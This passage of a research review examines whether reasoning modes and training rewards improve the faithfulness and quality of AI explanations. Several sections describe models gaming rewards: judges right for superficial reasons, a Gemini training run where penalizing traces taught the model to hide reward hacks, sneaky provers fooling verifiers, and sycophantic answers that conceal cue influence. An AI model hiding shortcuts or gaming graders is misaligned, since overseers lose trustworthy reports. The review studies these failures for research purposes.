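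The last column shows how much an expert's reference can leave out. Most of the models' criticisms differed from the expert's, but many of those that differed were relevant, supported by the study and strong enough to justify the verdict. In one case about hydroxychloroquine, the expert objected only to a hasty generalization, while the model also identified a relevant omission. Rationale agreement could therefore underrate a reasoning model that finds more valid objections. However, the acceptance rates may be too high, because the three models themselves judged relevance and sufficiency, and one of the researchers checked the criticisms against the studies knowing which model had written each explanation.

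Ghafoor and colleagues didn't run any model with and without thinking, so their results don't show what reasoning contributes to these explanations.

### Clinical notes

A model writing a clinical note has to stay close to what the doctor and patient said. The standard format, SOAP, covers what the patient reports, what the doctor observes, the assessment and the plan. In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) had three models write these notes from 326 conversations, turning reasoning on or off with each model's own setting. Faisal told the models to use only what the speakers had said, then scored the notes by their similarity to reference notes and had two language models grade them from 1 to 5.

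| Model | Similarity, reasoning off → on | Grade from GPT-5.4 mini | Grade from Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 → 0.454 | 4.10 → 3.28 | 4.70 → 3.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.506 → 0.500 | 3.99 → 3.97 | 4.50 → 4.56 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.498 → 0.494 | 3.95 → 3.93 | 4.38 → 4.50 |

Of the three models, GPT-5.4 wrote the best notes without reasoning and the worst with it. The other two models' scores barely changed, so the task alone can't explain the drop. GPT-5.4's scores also varied much more with reasoning on, which suggests that some notes failed badly, perhaps because the output was cut off, rather than that every note got slightly worse.

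The averages exaggerate the drop because they give equal weight to three datasets of very different sizes. The smallest has only ten conversations, and GPT-5.4 did especially badly on it. Its grade from GPT-5.4 mini fell from 4.1 to 2.5 there. If every conversation counts equally, that grade falls by about 0.4 points overall instead of 0.8. But Faisal found a decline on all three datasets, so the ten conversations aren't the only cause.

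Faisal suggests that good notes depend on condensing the conversation accurately and keeping to the format, so extended reasoning can add little. It cites a comparison of 95 models on 87 clinical text tasks, in which step-by-step prompting made 86.3% of the models worse. No doctors rated Faisal's notes, however. Because a note is mostly a record, the results are relevant to explanations that must report facts accurately, such as the repayment figures in the bank's letter, but they don't show whether reasoning improves the argument for a diagnosis.

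### What doctors think of the explanations

Ratings by doctors come closer to testing that argument. For *ClinicalMC* (2026), three medical experts with over ten years of experience graded models' clinical decisions, including the basis for the diagnosis, the alternatives considered and the treatment plan. On the English cases, the standard form of DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 9.00 out of 10 and the reasoning form scored 7.60. The reasoning form scored lower on three of the four parts of the grade and the same on the fourth.

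This is a matched comparison, but the grade covers both the decisions and the reasons for them, so a worse treatment plan would lower it even if the explanation were excellent. DeepSeek-V3.2 was also the only model in the R-Align study that gave wrong reasons for correct verdicts more often when it was thinking, so the result may reflect a weakness in this model's reasoning mode rather than a general problem with reasoning in medicine.

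*MedGuideX* (2026) separates the quality of the explanation from that of the answer more cleanly, because it compares two models' explanations on 30 cases that both had diagnosed correctly. Physicians who didn't know which model had written which explanation preferred the medical reasoning of the specialized MedGuideX-9B to that of GPT-5, but found the two about equally clear. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show the effect of a reasoning stage, but the same method would work well for comparing one model with thinking on and off.

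DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, a standard model, would be good candidates for a comparison of medical explanations because they answer medical questions about equally well. *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models* found R1 only 2.5% more accurate on China's medical licensing exam. *Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China's National Medical Licensing Examination* tested later versions on 19 years of questions and found that they were almost equally accurate and made many of the same mistakes. Both studies measured accuracy, not the quality of explanations, but physicians could compare the reasons the two models give on the many questions that both answer correctly.

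Such a comparison would need to control for length. *Punching Above Its Weight* compared R1 with OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, on questions about pancreatic cancer. The two were about equally accurate, but raters gave R1 higher marks for logical coherence (a median of 5 against 4). R1's answers were also more than twice as long, at 544 characters against 248. The longer answers may have contained better arguments, or the extra detail may have impressed the raters. Reasoning models also wrote more in the moral dilemmas, so a preference for long answers could make their explanations look better than they are.

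Raters can also favor a model on one quality but not on another. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, three senior orthopedic specialists rated explanations for patients with low back pain. They gave ChatGPT 5.1 higher marks for understanding and reasoning (4.55 against 4.14 out of 5), but the two models scored almost the same on how well the evidence supported their reasons. DeepSeek V3.2 scored slightly higher on trust and satisfaction, though not significantly.

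Ratings also depend on whether the raters see the answer or the trace. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) scored the reasoning in DeepSeek-R1's answers and in its traces separately. The answers scored about 8 points higher on one measure, and the traces about 13 points higher on another.

### How far a pattern goes

Reasoning seems to help most when the model can work out the explanation from the evidence it is given, as in the logic problems and, less strongly, the medical cases. Three of the four models also gave better reasons in preference judging, which fits this pattern because a judge can check both responses for the decisive fault. Reasoning helps less when the model mainly has to report what someone said, and it can hurt when people expect an ordinary reading of a sentence.

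The type of task still doesn't reliably predict how reasoning will affect a particular model. On the same clinical notes, GPT-5.4 lost about ten times as much similarity to the reference as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the same materials-science questions, the effect of step-by-step prompting ranged from a loss of 16 points for Gemma-4-31B to a gain of 4 for Gemma-4-E2B. A bank that wants better explanations of why borrowers default has reason to try a thinking mode, but it needs to test its own model on past cases with known causes before relying on it.

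## Why can training for correct answers leave explanations no better?

Reasoning improves the explanations of some models but not others, perhaps partly because of what their training rewarded. Most reasoning models learn through outcome-only training, which rewards the final answer regardless of the reasons given for it. This can make a model more accurate without improving its explanations, and in some experiments it made the explanations worse.

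### What the reward can't tell apart

Suppose the bank trains its model on old applications and gives a reward of 1 whenever the verdict follows the bank's policy. The policy requires the bank to refuse the first applicant, whose repayments take up 45% of income. The table compares this reward with one that also requires the right reason.

| Verdict | Stated reason | Reward for the answer alone | Reward for answer and reason |
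|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Repayments exceed 40% of income | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse | The district has many defaults | 1 | 0 |
| Approve | Income is high enough | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the bank uses DeepSeek's method, which reinforces above-average attempts. In 16 attempts, the model refuses four times because of the repayments, refuses four times because of the district, and approves eight times. If only the answer counts, each refusal earns a reward of 1, which is 0.5 above the average. Training reinforces all eight refusals equally, so the model could end up refusing every time and still cite the district in half of its letters.

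If the score also depends on the reason, the average falls to 0.25. Attempts that cite the repayments then score 0.75 above the average, while those that cite the district score 0.25 below it, the same as the approvals.

If a shortcut and careful work earn equal reward, explanations might not improve. For them to get worse, the shortcut has to earn more. Suppose the model calculates the repayment share correctly for 85% of applicants, but could reach the right verdict for 90% from the district alone. Training will then favor relying on the district. If the district gave the right verdict for only 60%, training would favor the calculation. Outcome-only training should therefore do the most harm where a superficial feature often predicts the answer, and less on problems that are hard to guess, such as competition mathematics. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces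 a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help test such predictions.

### Judges trained on verdicts alone

Judging which of two responses is better is a task where shortcuts often work, since there are only two possible verdicts and the better response is often also the longer or tidier one. Lai and colleagues trained two judges, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two ways. The outcome-only rule was

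R = 1 if the verdict matches the label, and 0 otherwise.

Their own method, R-Align, used a stricter rule:

R = 1 if the verdict matches the label and the analysis passes the check against the reference reasons, and 0 otherwise.

All other training settings were the same. Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive to check every attempt during training, so GPT-OSS-120B checked them instead. The table gives label accuracy first and spurious correctness second, in percent.

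| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 72.9 / 45.8 | 82.7 / 24.6 | 62.2 / 45.2 |
| 8B, verdict only | 72.9 / 44.6 | 89.2 / 25.9 | 63.7 / 47.4 |
| 8B, verdict and reasons | 73.1 / 34.6 | 89.8 / 21.7 | 63.6 / 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 74.1 / 40.0 | 87.9 / 20.1 | 65.2 / 36.9 |
| 14B, verdict only | 75.5 / 46.9 | 88.1 / 29.0 | 65.7 / 45.7 |
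| 14B, verdict and reasons | 76.3 / 29.2 | 92.0 / 14.6 | 65.7 / 26.9 |

Outcome-only training made the 14B judge slightly more accurate on all three collections but made its reasons clearly worse. Out of 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, it would get 755 right instead of 741, but only 401 of those for the right reasons, down from 445. With the stricter rule, it would get 763 right, 540 of them for the right reasons.

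Outcome-only training hardly changed the 8B judge's reasons. The judge's spurious correctness fell by about one point on HelpSteer3 and rose by one or two points on the other collections. On RewardBench 2, its accuracy improved so much that it gave the right verdict for the right reasons on 66.1% of pairs, up from 62.4%. Lai and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the outcome encourages superficial shortcuts, but their evidence comes almost entirely from the larger judge.

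The test also partly favors the stricter rule. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference reasons for both the training data and the benchmark, so a judge trained to match Gemini's reasons would naturally score well. The outcome-only judge wasn't trained to match them, so the decline in its reasons is more informative than the exact size of its gap to R-Align.

### How reasons become superficial

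The Qwen team's experiment in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* is less open to this objection because its reference reasons came from human experts. The team again compared two rewards and kept the rest of the training the same. The first was 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The second multiplied this by a score for the reasons:

R = R_outcome × R_rationale, with R_rationale = (1/H) Σ P(k).

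H is the number of points the experts made, and P(k) is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match one of those points. The sum adds P(k) for every position k that holds a matching reason. Suppose the experts made four points and the judge lists five reasons, of which the first and third match. P(1) is 1 and P(3) is 2/3, so the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons had matched instead, the score would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16. The judge therefore scores higher when it puts the important reasons first. It scores zero if its verdict is wrong.

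Before this training, the judge recovered 25.1% of the experts' points on the HelpSteer3 cases. Outcome-only training reduced that share to 21.1%, while rewarding the reasons as well raised it to 37.2%. On creative writing, which was not the subject of the training data, the share fell from 23.9% to 16.8% with the outcome-only reward and rose only to 25.3% with the combined reward. Rewarding reasons on one kind of task therefore prevented the decline on another but produced little improvement there.

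The two judges earned almost the same outcome reward throughout training, so monitoring that number alone would not have revealed how much their reasons differed. DeepSeek-R1 labeled each reason for seven flaws, including one-sided praise, which praises one response without comparing it to the other. This flaw appeared in 17.8% of the reasons before training, 62.0% after outcome-only training, and 0.05% after training with the combined reward. Reasons about style alone and unverifiable claims also became more common under the outcome-only reward. The Qwen team suggests that the judge stopped looking for specific errors because this took effort and hardly increased its reward.

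The figures for one-sided praise probably exaggerate the improvement. The experts' lists contain only specific faults, so the combined reward would have discouraged even justified praise. But the rise to 62.0% doesn't depend on those lists, because the outcome-only judge was not trained on them.

The Qwen team also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The judge learned to list good reasons and then give a verdict that contradicted them. This failure is the reverse of spurious correctness, and it shows why the reward needs to cover both the reasons and the verdict.

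Both experiments started from Qwen3 models that could already reason, so they show the effect of further training on verdicts rather than how the original reasoning training affected explanations. This may be why their results look so different from those of the comparisons in which thinking improved the reasons given by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-4B. A reasoning stage lets a judge check both responses, but training that rewards only the verdict may not encourage it to do so.

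### Better reasons also made better judges

In the Qwen team's experiment, rewarding reasons improved the judges' verdicts as well as their justifications. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, the 14B judge scored 79.1% with the combined reward and 70.0% with the outcome-only one. A 30B judge scored 82.0% and 75.7%, respectively. The gains on another test, RM-Bench, were 2 to 3 points.

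The judges were also more useful for training other models. The Qwen team used each of the two 30B judges to train a chatbot, then tested it on Arena Hard v2, a collection of difficult requests. The chatbot's creative-writing score rose from 41.1% before this training to 62.0% with the outcome-only judge and 69.1% with the other. On the remaining requests, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The team suggests that creative requests benefit more because they contain requirements, such as word limits, that a careless judge fails to check.

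Lai and colleagues used their judges to train Qwen3-8B as a general assistant. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 53.9 before this training. The table shows its average afterward for each judge that supplied the reward.

| How the judge was trained | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Verdict only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Verdict and reasons | 59.7 | 61.7 |

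Assistants trained with judges that had learned from reasons scored about 2 points higher than those trained with outcome-only judges. Most of this gain came from two tests of general conversation. With the 8B judges, however, the assistant followed precise instructions less well when the judge had learned from reasons (26.9 against 30.3). With every judge, training also lowered the assistant's scores on the 2025 AIME and on graduate-level science questions. Most of these drops were small, but with the outcome-only 8B judge the AIME score fell from 67.6 to 58.3.

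Across their judges, Lai and colleagues found that the assistant's average correlated far more strongly with the fidelity score than with accuracy (0.95 against 0.37 on HelpSteer3). But there were only a handful of judges, and one of them, RRM-32B, gave the worst reasons and had an assistant that deteriorated during training. That single extreme case could have created much of the correlation with fidelity. The 14B judges are a counterexample, because outcome-only training made the judge's reasons worse, yet the assistant scored slightly higher (59.4 against 59.1).

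### Are traces more honest if nobody grades them?

Outcome-only training may also have an advantage, because it gives the model no reward for hiding a bad reason. If developers rewarded traces for looking sensible, the model might learn to write sensible-looking traces regardless of how it reached its answers. When only the answer is rewarded, the bank's model could write "this district has many defaults" in its trace without losing any reward, and an auditor could then find the problem.

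Google produced the opposite case by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or reward hacks (ways of scoring well without properly doing the task), also applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

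During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Anyone who judged the training by the reasoning traces alone would have thought that the model was behaving better.

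Google compared this with a similar run in which the traces were hidden from the grader. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Both runs were small, and the one with the penalty was not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Even with the penalty, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts.

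This is good evidence that penalizing admissions in a trace makes the trace less faithful. It is weaker evidence that outcome-only training makes traces more faithful, because mentions stayed the same in the comparison run. Not penalizing a trace also doesn't make it clear or complete. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, mixed English with Chinese in its traces.

The argument also applies only to the trace. Developers usually do grade the reply, and DeepSeek's helpfulness score for R1 applied only to the reply. A grader may prefer a reply that gives a proper argument to one that admits to following a professor's hint. This could be one reason Young found so many cues that appeared in traces but not in replies, though nobody has tested it by training the same model with and without a grade on the reply.

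The judge experiments don't refute the argument, because they measured agreement with reference reasons, not faithfulness. If training leads a judge to prefer responses with bullet points, and it then gives the bullet points as its reason, its explanation agrees less with the reference reasons but is still faithful. A judge rewarded for citing empathy might also learn to mention empathy while still basing its verdicts on bullet points. The improved verdicts suggest that training changed more than the explanations, since better wording alone wouldn't have raised a JudgeBench score by 9 points. But neither study changed the responses to find out what the verdicts depended on.

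### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behavior

Not every reward on an explanation encourages a model to hide things. It depends on what the reward compares the explanation with.

| Training method | What the explanation has to match | Kind of improvement it aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding verdict and reasons | Reasons from experts or a reference judgment | Rationale agreement |
| Counterfactual simulation training | The model's own answer to a changed question | Faithfulness |
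| Similarity reward | A tutor's explanation | Rationale agreement |
| Prover-verifier training | Whether the answer is right, as judged by a smaller model | Error verifiability |

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses the simulatability test as a reward. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as the user's own opinion, and then answers it again without the cue. An observer reads the reasoning behind the first answer and predicts the second. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.

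If the observer's prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state that the cue influenced it, with up to ten attempts until the observer predicts correctly. Training then makes the faithful rewrite more likely and the original less likely. The model doesn't learn to ignore the cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which their husband had been saving, and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B noted the user's opinion in its reasoning, then called the act minor and agreed, without admitting that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before.

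A model could pass part of this test by blaming the cue every time. Hase and Potts therefore combine two rates:

G = √(recall × specificity).

Recall is the share of changed answers that the observer classifies as changed, and specificity is the share of unchanged answers it classifies as unchanged. If the reasoning always attributed the answer to the cue and the observer always accepted that explanation, recall would be 100%, but specificity and G would both be 0.

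Training raised G for GPT-OSS-120B by 31 to 48 points on four datasets covering everyday inference, ethics and law. On the inference questions, recall rose from 12% to 87%, while the observer wrongly suspected the cue in fewer than 3% of unaffected cases. The model also improved on cues it had not seen in training, and a smaller model trained on general-knowledge questions also improved on science, ethics and medicine.

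Longer reasoning did not have this effect. When Hase and Potts raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort without any special training, the observer did about equally well at every level. Telling a standard 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model exactly how the test worked did help, but training still beat the best instructions by 25 points. If a developer wants reasoning that discloses outside influences, rewarding that disclosure seems to work much better than making the reasoning longer.

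The method did far less for ordinary changes to a question, such as asking about a different mineral or replacing "most" with "least", where the observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from more predictable answers, not from the reasoning. Learning to admit to cues didn't help with these changes, or vice versa, so Hase and Potts had to train separate models.

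Another weakness was cues that argued against an option, such as a comment saying that the option was incorrect and should not be shown to a language model. For the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, G rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favored an option, but only from 53% to 57% on cues that opposed one. The model seems to have learned to report only certain kinds of influence. Training on cues such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key might therefore not teach the bank's model to mention the district, which is a different kind of influence.

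Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points, though Hase and Potts think they could avoid this by also rewarding correct answers. With the rewriting step, GPT-OSS-120B reached a G of 78% after two hours. Plain reinforcement learning needed more than ten hours and lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187. With rewriting, the length hardly changed, so faithful reasoning doesn't have to be longer.

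Google's penalty and this method both train the model on its reasoning, with opposite results. The penalty discouraged mentioning a shortcut, whether or not the model had taken one. Hase and Potts's reward depends on whether the reasoning fits what the model actually does, so the model loses reward for hiding an influence or inventing one. But they tested only the reasoning before the answer. GPT-OSS-120B is also the model whose replies never mentioned a cue in Young's tests, and it is unknown whether more honest reasoning would change that.

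### Rewarding resemblance to a tutor's explanation

Some developers want a model to teach, and an expert's explanation may be a better target for that than an honest account of the model's own process. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained a model for the Italian medical school entrance exam, using questions with tutors' step-by-step explanations. They started from an Italian version of an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

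A small language model turned each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The reward was

R = 4 × [cos(g, t) − cos(g, a)],

where g is the vector for the model's explanation, t is the one for the tutor's, and a is the average for a random set of explanations. The cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The formula subtracts the similarity to the average because all explanations in this field resemble one another. For instance, an explanation with a similarity of 0.85 to the tutor's and 0.65 to the average would earn 0.8. The model also earned separate rewards for the right answer, the right format, and writing something in its reasoning stage.

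Three language models then compared explanations from differently trained versions without knowing which was which. Pappone and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The version trained for similarity scored 1,554 and the starting model scored 1,467, a gap that means the trained version wins about 62% of comparisons between the two. A version rewarded for sharing words with the tutor's text scored 1,507, and one rewarded by a language-model judge scored 1,481.

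The starting model answered 46.5% of a set of logic, mathematics and physics questions correctly. Training raised this to 58.1% with the similarity reward and 58.0% with each of the other two. Since accuracy was almost the same, the higher rating probably reflects the explanations themselves. The study didn't include a model rewarded only for correct answers and format, so it can't show how much an explanation reward adds to that training.

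Pappone and colleagues describe the result as an improvement in faithfulness, but their study did not test what determined the model's answers. The language models judged the explanations for soundness, clarity, completeness and focus, criteria that are closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. No students or tutors took part.

The similarity reward takes little compute but may be easy to exploit. An explanation that copies the tutor's argument but reverses one step could still have a very similar vector. The rewards are also added together, so a wrong answer still gets some reward if its explanation resembles the tutor's. The Qwen team avoided this by multiplying its two scores, so a wrong verdict gets zero reward.

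### Rewarding solutions that are easy to check

An older approach rewards a model for writing solutions that a weaker reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on school arithmetic and found that rewarding only the correct answer could make the written solutions harder to check. This is the same problem of error verifiability.

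Their remedy alternates between training two models. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, and then a larger prover learns to write solutions in one of two roles. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions, which makes it harder to fool. Tricks don't work for the helpful prover for long, because the verifier stops treating anything that also appears in wrong solutions as a sign of correctness.

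As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only the small verifier supplied the reward. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The same training process can therefore make correct work easier to confirm or wrong work more convincing, depending on the prover's role.

The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers, a loss known as the legibility tax. On school arithmetic, a bank might accept a few more mistakes if its staff could catch most of them. The loss could matter more on problems that a model can solve only with a long and messy trace. Reflect-and-rephrase might avoid this loss, because it changes only the justification, not the answer.

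## How should a difference between a reasoning and a standard variant be read?

A model's explanations can depend on what its training rewarded, but its scores can also depend on how researchers compare it with another model. Suppose the bank runs its model with and without thinking, and credit officers approve 80% of the explanations in one setting and 75% in the other. The gap might come from the effect of reasoning on the explanations, or from different weights, a token limit, the choice of text to grade, or the graders' preferences.

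### Two variants may differ in more than reasoning

A difference between a reasoning and a standard variant is better evidence about the effect of reasoning when the two share weights than when they are related models with different weights. It is weak evidence when the models are unrelated, like GPT-4o and QwQ.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 49 models respond to people who need emotional support. Language models scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on qualities such as knowing when not to give advice. The team first compared unrelated models and wrongly concluded that reasoning lowers the scores. They withdrew that conclusion after switching thinking on and off in 11 models, none of which did significantly worse with thinking on. The pooled change was +0.17, with a 95% confidence interval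 from −0.17 to +0.57, so a large loss is unlikely and a modest benefit is still possible.

Differences between sibling models are hard to interpret. In *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the original Qwen3-4B, which has a thinking switch, solved 68.0% of the AIME 2024 problems with thinking on and 23.3% with it off. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, solved 63.3%. Thinking therefore seems to add either 45 points or 5, depending on which model serves as the standard one. The Instruct model did so well because it writes long working in its reply, averaging almost 10,000 tokens per problem. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, however, it scored 42.3%, below the original's 47.0% with thinking off. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing accuracy across models with different later training, and the same warning should apply to comparing explanations.

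Asking a standard model to think step by step doesn't turn it into a reasoning model. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of how well models recall facts, trained thinking consistently improved both measures. Step-by-step prompting improved one and worsened the other for Google's Gemma 3 models. The paper acknowledges that the models also differ in size and data, so training may not fully explain the difference.

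Even when thinking is the only thing that changes, the result applies only to the model tested. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested two models with and without thinking on tasks that involve manipulating individual characters. Thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognizing palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B, which already scored close to the maximum on several tasks.

### The "off" setting may leave some reasoning on

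When a user turns thinking off, the model may reason in its reply instead. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from three sizes of Qwen3 on MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, classified each output as no reasoning, reasoning inside the thinking block, or "implicit" reasoning, where the thinking block is empty but the visible reply contains a chain of thought. With thinking off, GPT-OSS-20B classified 92% to 100% of the outputs as implicit reasoning.

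That figure overstates the leak. The paper's sample prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step, so a model that follows it will usually be classed as "implicit". Counts of words such as "wait" and "hmm" indicate a smaller leak. Across the MATH500 test, Qwen3-8B used them 83,703 times with thinking on and 646 times with it off, so the switch suppresses most of this behavior but not all of it. The standard model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never used them.

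Wang and colleagues also trained several versions of one base model, which gives a better comparison. One version learned only to answer directly, and another learned to answer either directly or after thinking. With thinking off, the two-mode version solved 77.4% of MATH500 using 2,971 tokens per answer, while the direct-only version solved 53.1% using 430. On the AIME problems, little reasoning leaked into the two-mode version's direct answers, which averaged 854 tokens. Researchers therefore can't assume that a leak will be the same size on every task.

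Leakage makes the effect of reasoning look smaller. If the model reasons anyway in a share q of its "off" replies, and this works as well as proper thinking, then

measured difference = (1 − q) × true difference.

Suppose reasoning raises the share of good explanations from 60% to 80%, but the model still reasons in half of its replies when reasoning is switched off. The "off" setting will then score 70%, and the measured gain will be 10 points instead of 20. A finding of no difference could mean that reasoning doesn't matter, or that both variants were reasoning. When the model reasons in an "off" reply, its working also appears in the text that the user reads, which could make the "off" variant seem more open about how it reached its answer.

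Later training can increase the leakage of thinking into the non-thinking mode. *Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) studied three models that received extra training on mathematics with thinking off. The researchers measured the average difference in internal activity between each model's two modes, and found that training had pushed the "off" mode toward the "on" mode. Reversing that shift while nine trained versions were answering removed 42% to 79% of the accuracy the training had added. Adding the difference to the models without the extra training reproduced 92% to 110% of the best trained version's gain. A better non-thinking mode may therefore be, in part, a thinking mode that doesn't use the thinking block. These tests covered only competition mathematics.

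### Token limits can cut the reasoning model off

Most tests limit how many tokens a model may write. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a common mistake, in which a researcher tests a reasoning model with a limit copied from a test of standard models. The reasoning model uses up the limit before it reaches an answer, and the scoring program marks the attempt wrong.

A token limit can greatly lower a model's score by cutting off its outputs. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model scored 51.6% with a limit of 256 tokens, which cut off 59.2% of its outputs. With a limit of 512 tokens, which cut off 3.0%, it scored 92.0%. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens added about one percentage point.

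*LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem at a much higher token limit. Its tasks require long, methodical output. In one, the model plans a trip around flights and fixed dates, and in another, called Countdown, it combines given numbers to reach a target. The reasoning models could write up to 16,000 tokens, and the standard models up to 4,000 or 10,000. The table shows results for 100 problems of each kind, with the last column in percent.

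| Task | Model | Finished | Correct | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (standard) | 99 | 95 | 96 |
| Travel plan | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 56 | 54 | 96 |
| Travel plan | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (standard) | 94 | 86 | 92 |
| Travel plan | R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | 77 | 71 | 92 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (standard) | 78 | 55 | 71 |
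| Countdown | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 52 | 51 | 98 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (standard) | 68 | 61 | 90 |
| Countdown | R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | 51 | 47 | 92 |

The reasoning models got fewer problems right in every pair, but among finished answers they did at least as well as the standard models. That doesn't prove the two are equally good, because the problems the reasoning models finished may have been the easier ones. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B left 44 travel plans unfinished. With unlimited room, it might have solved anywhere from none to all of them, for a total between 54 and 98. The standard model's 95 lies inside that range, so the test doesn't show which model plans better.

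How a study handles unfinished answers can decide its result. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gave GPT-5 binary addition problems at medium reasoning effort. The output limit cut off between 3% and 25% of the responses, depending on the format, and the study counted these as wrong. Excluding the unfinished responses would have raised accuracy by as much as 58 percentage points at some problem sizes.

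Fixing incomplete answers can change which variant a study is testing. In *Same question, different history* (2026), the reasoning model GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer only about 23% of the time under the original settings. The researchers turned its reasoning off, and the rate rose to about 95%. This was sensible for a study of how models assign historical credit, but anyone who cited the new answers as coming from a reasoning model would be describing its standard mode.

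A simple safeguard is to report how often each variant finishes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares thinking and non-thinking variants only if they produce usable answers at similar rates, and all ten of its pairs were within 2%. A study of explanations also needs to check whether the explanation is complete, because an output limit can cut off the reasons after the answer has been given. If the bank's letter opens with "refused" and then stops, a program will mark the verdict correct, even though a rater will find the explanation terrible.

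### The two scores may describe different texts

A comparison between a reasoning model and a standard model can reverse depending on whether researchers grade the reasoning model's traces or its replies. In Young's cue tests, the traces of the open-weight model Step-3.5-Flash contained words connected with the cue in 97.8% of cases, and its replies did in 3.0%. If a standard model mentioned the cue in 20% of its replies, Step-3.5-Flash would lead by almost 78 points on its traces and trail by 17 on its replies.

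Graders may also reward traces for their style alone. Nyandwi and colleagues found self-correction in roughly 21% to 55% of thinking models' responses, depending on the benchmark, compared with 3% to 15% for standard models. Thinking models also acknowledged uncertainty more often (25% to 85%, against 4% to 28%). A scoring guide that gives credit for weighing alternatives would favor the trace even if both models gave the user the same reply. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that phrases imitating reflection can sway reasoning models acting as judges, whatever the quality of the answer. A fair comparison of what users get should therefore score only the replies.

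### Judges have preferences of their own

Language models grade most of the explanations in these studies. Reasoning models often write longer or more structured replies, so a grader biased toward or against length or structure can favor one variant.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured preferences for length and formatting using pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In others, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other one. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge chose the longer or formatted answer every time.

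Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including the same five, and found almost no length bias. They measured it by correlating each judge's verdicts on ordinary pairs of answers with the difference in length between the two answers.

| Judge | Bias toward markdown (Soumik) | Bias toward length (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
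|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

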